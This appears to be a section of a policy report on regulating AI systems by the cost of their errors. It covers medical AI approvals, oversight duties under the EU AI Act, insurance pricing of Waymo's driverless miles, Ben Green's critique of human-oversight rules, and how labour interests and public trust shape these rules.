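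The FDA estimated that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. A test that misses 13 percent of cases is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise go unexamined, though it would be a poor substitute for an excellent specialist.

The FDA has since cleared two competing eye tests, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. In 2022, Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident they are normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. If ChestLink misses a tumour, the error could be more serious than a false alarm from an eye test, because the patient may have no repeat X-ray scheduled.

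### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a programme that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state has an office that can relax rules for limited trials of AI. The system checks the patient's prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

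The programme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. These limits keep the system away from many drugs that people misuse or resell. Renewing a prescription is safer than writing the first one, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. Waiting for a doctor can also be risky, since a patient may run out of blood-pressure tablets.

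Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone in that class. If they found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the true rate of such errors below 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. A review of this size is enough to expose a common fault, such as failing to ask about pregnancy. It could easily miss a dangerous drug interaction that affects one patient in 5,000, so the programme also needs checks after the review ends.

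Both IDx-DR's maker and Doctronic accepted responsibility for their systems' errors and took out malpractice insurance. No doctor made the decision, so there was no obvious clinician to hold responsible.

### High-risk uses and human oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, regardless of how often it is wrong. The high-risk category covers listed uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. It also covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as lifts and some toys. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle laws.

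This approach follows error cost closely, since a wrong decision in any of the listed uses can badly harm someone who had no say in choosing the system. But the Act exempts some systems in these fields if they only prepare material for a human decision and don't profile individuals. A company can therefore avoid most of the duties by putting a person at the end of the process, and the exemption is only safe if that person really makes the decision.

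Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, reject its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. Making overseers aware of automation bias may also achieve less than legislators hoped, since training did not help people in Skitka's experiments notice what the machine had missed. For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. This is more promising than the arrangement in Skitka's experiments, where two-person crews worked together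 and did no better than individuals.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, not because the harm from a wrong hiring or benefits decision had changed.

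The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, requires makers to assess hazards from a machine's autonomous behaviour. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must let a remote supervisor receive information from it and stop it. The regulation exempts most electrical household appliances because other product laws cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is likely to be exempt, while a robot mower is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a humanoid that does housework. Stopping a walking robot remotely could also cause it to fall.

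### How insurers price driverless miles

A permit either allows a vehicle to operate or doesn't, but liability can add a cost to each mile it drives. The hospital in the earlier example had no financial reason to ask a radiologist, because the patient bore most of the loss from a missed tumour. If courts made the hospital compensate the patient in full, asking a radiologist would cost it less than not asking.

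An insurer estimates this cost in advance by multiplying the expected number of claims by the average cost of each. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites 11 liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, two for injuries and the rest for property damage. Human drivers would have faced about 100 claims over that distance. At an illustrative average of $20,000 per claim, Waymo's expected liability would be about 0.9 cents a mile, compared with about 8 cents for human drivers.

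The calculation becomes much harder when a company enters a new city or changes its software, because the old record may no longer apply. Insurers have a standard method for combining a short local record with a broader average:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z, called the credibility, is a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the amount of local experience. Jang applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo had to report these crashes regardless of fault, so they are much more common than liability claims. The average for the four cities was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

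| City | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on local record (Z) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin had the highest crash rate, but its estimated rate is about the same as those for San Francisco and Los Angeles because Waymo had driven so little in Austin. This is fair to Waymo if its early crashes there were bad luck. If Austin is harder for the cars, the insurer will charge too little until Waymo has driven more there.

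For a city with no record, Jang's model uses records from places with similar streets, pedestrian numbers and human crash rates. Its estimate for Boston, for example, relies mainly on San Francisco's record. The model also accounts for different software versions.

| New city | Median predicted crashes per million miles | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.35 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.94 |
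| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.28 |

All three medians are far below the rate in any city where Waymo had a record, probably because they don't include the effect of the software version most of the cars were using. In Jang's model, that version multiplies the crash rate by about six. Applying the same factor to the predictions gives between four and seven crashes per million miles, which is in line with the other cities. An insurer that used the unadjusted medians would probably charge much too little.

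The ranges are more useful because they show how uncertain the estimate is before any local driving. Local driving then changes the estimate quickly. For Boston, a million miles without a crash would lower the median to 0.55, and three crashes would raise it to 2.19. Jang also found that, with only four cities, borrowing from similar cities predicted no better than treating all cities alike. In simulations, detecting an advantage reliably took about 12 cities.

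An insurer facing this much uncertainty would normally charge more, making it more expensive to expand into unfamiliar places. But California lets companies insure themselves, so a rich company can avoid having an outsider judge its risk. Liability is also a weak incentive when the driver of a supervised car takes the blame, a situation Elish called the moral crumple zone.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

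In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argued that people mostly can't do this job, because they miss the algorithm's errors and overrule it at the wrong times. Green also argued that the policies offer a safeguard that doesn't work, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and to blame the people overseeing them when something goes wrong.

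The first objection fits the laboratory evidence well. California's traffic law illustrates the second, though Green was writing about government decisions. The state defines an autonomous vehicle as Level 3 or higher, so the permit stages don't apply to a Level 2 system such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A Level 2 car can steer through the same streets as an autonomous vehicle and can also hit pedestrians, but its owner needs only an ordinary driving licence. The law treats the driver as an adequate safeguard, without requiring the maker to prove that drivers catch the system's errors.

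Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. Testing the oversight can be cheap. California could measure how often remote assistants make mistakes, which the present training rules leave out, by having companies send them recorded scenes with known answers, mixed in with real requests. If an assistant team answered 1,000 test questions about school buses without a mistake, its true error rate on such questions would probably be below 0.3 percent.

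Regulators could instead require proof of how well the whole arrangement performs, with or without a person in it. The eye test's trial measured this for software working alone, and the Swedish mammography trial measured it for software working with radiologists. A company could then remove a person who didn't improve the results. This approach is better where errors are common enough to measure and someone eventually learns the right answer. It doesn't work as well for road deaths, which are too rare, or for hiring, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. In those cases regulators have to test each part of the arrangement, including the person.

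A defender of human oversight could also reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to hear their side and explain the decision. That is a good reason to provide an appeal, but an appeal requires an official with the time and power to change the result. A clerk who approves hundreds of decisions a day doesn't check them effectively or give people a fair hearing.

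### Jobs, trust and tolerance of machine errors

Error cost explains much of the pattern in these rules, including the extra test miles for trucks and the drugs that Utah left out, but not all of it. In 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human driver in self-driving trucks. The bill's supporters argued that the trucks were dangerous, but a union leader also estimated that removing drivers would eliminate 250,000 jobs in the state, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). When the DMV allowed driverless trucks on the roads in April 2026, the Teamsters union again objected, citing both jobs and safety, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*.

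Safety and jobs are also hard to separate as motives for the law on remote helpers. Firefighters, highway patrol officers and unions supported the law, while Tesla, Zoox and industry groups opposed it. One version required any contractor that supplied local technicians to employ at least 50 of them. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) called this "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure. It noted that a small tow company might reach a stranded car sooner, but that the rule could create jobs.

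Unions have political influence as well. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions told Newsom their support for any presidential campaign would depend on nine AI bills, and that he signed seven of them. The new laws include limits on using AI in patient care and in firing workers. These limits may still be good policy, since workers are often the first to see a system fail, and firefighters had dealt with blocked streets themselves. But a rule that requires more people is weak evidence that those people prevent errors.

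Regulators can decide on a permit without considering its effect on jobs. When San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee objected that Waymo would harm taxi drivers, the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that this was a matter of general policy, outside its review of the safety plan. The commission also set aside the agency's warning that stopped cars could block trolley tracks, because the DMV is responsible for road safety.

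Whether regulators trust a company also affects its permits. By June 2026, the DMV had acted against only two driverless car companies: Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021, and Cruise, which lost its permit after the dragging in San Francisco, amid claims that it had misrepresented the crash. A regulator that depends on a company's own data has good reason to punish dishonesty heavily, because false reports make every other estimate of risk unreliable.

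The public also seems to judge machines more harshly than people. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, nearly all in crashes involving human drivers. Yet in a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Some of that caution is reasonable, since a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once and most companies don't publish the mileage needed to check their safety. But if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road until people feel comfortable also leads to avoidable deaths. In the same poll, 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.
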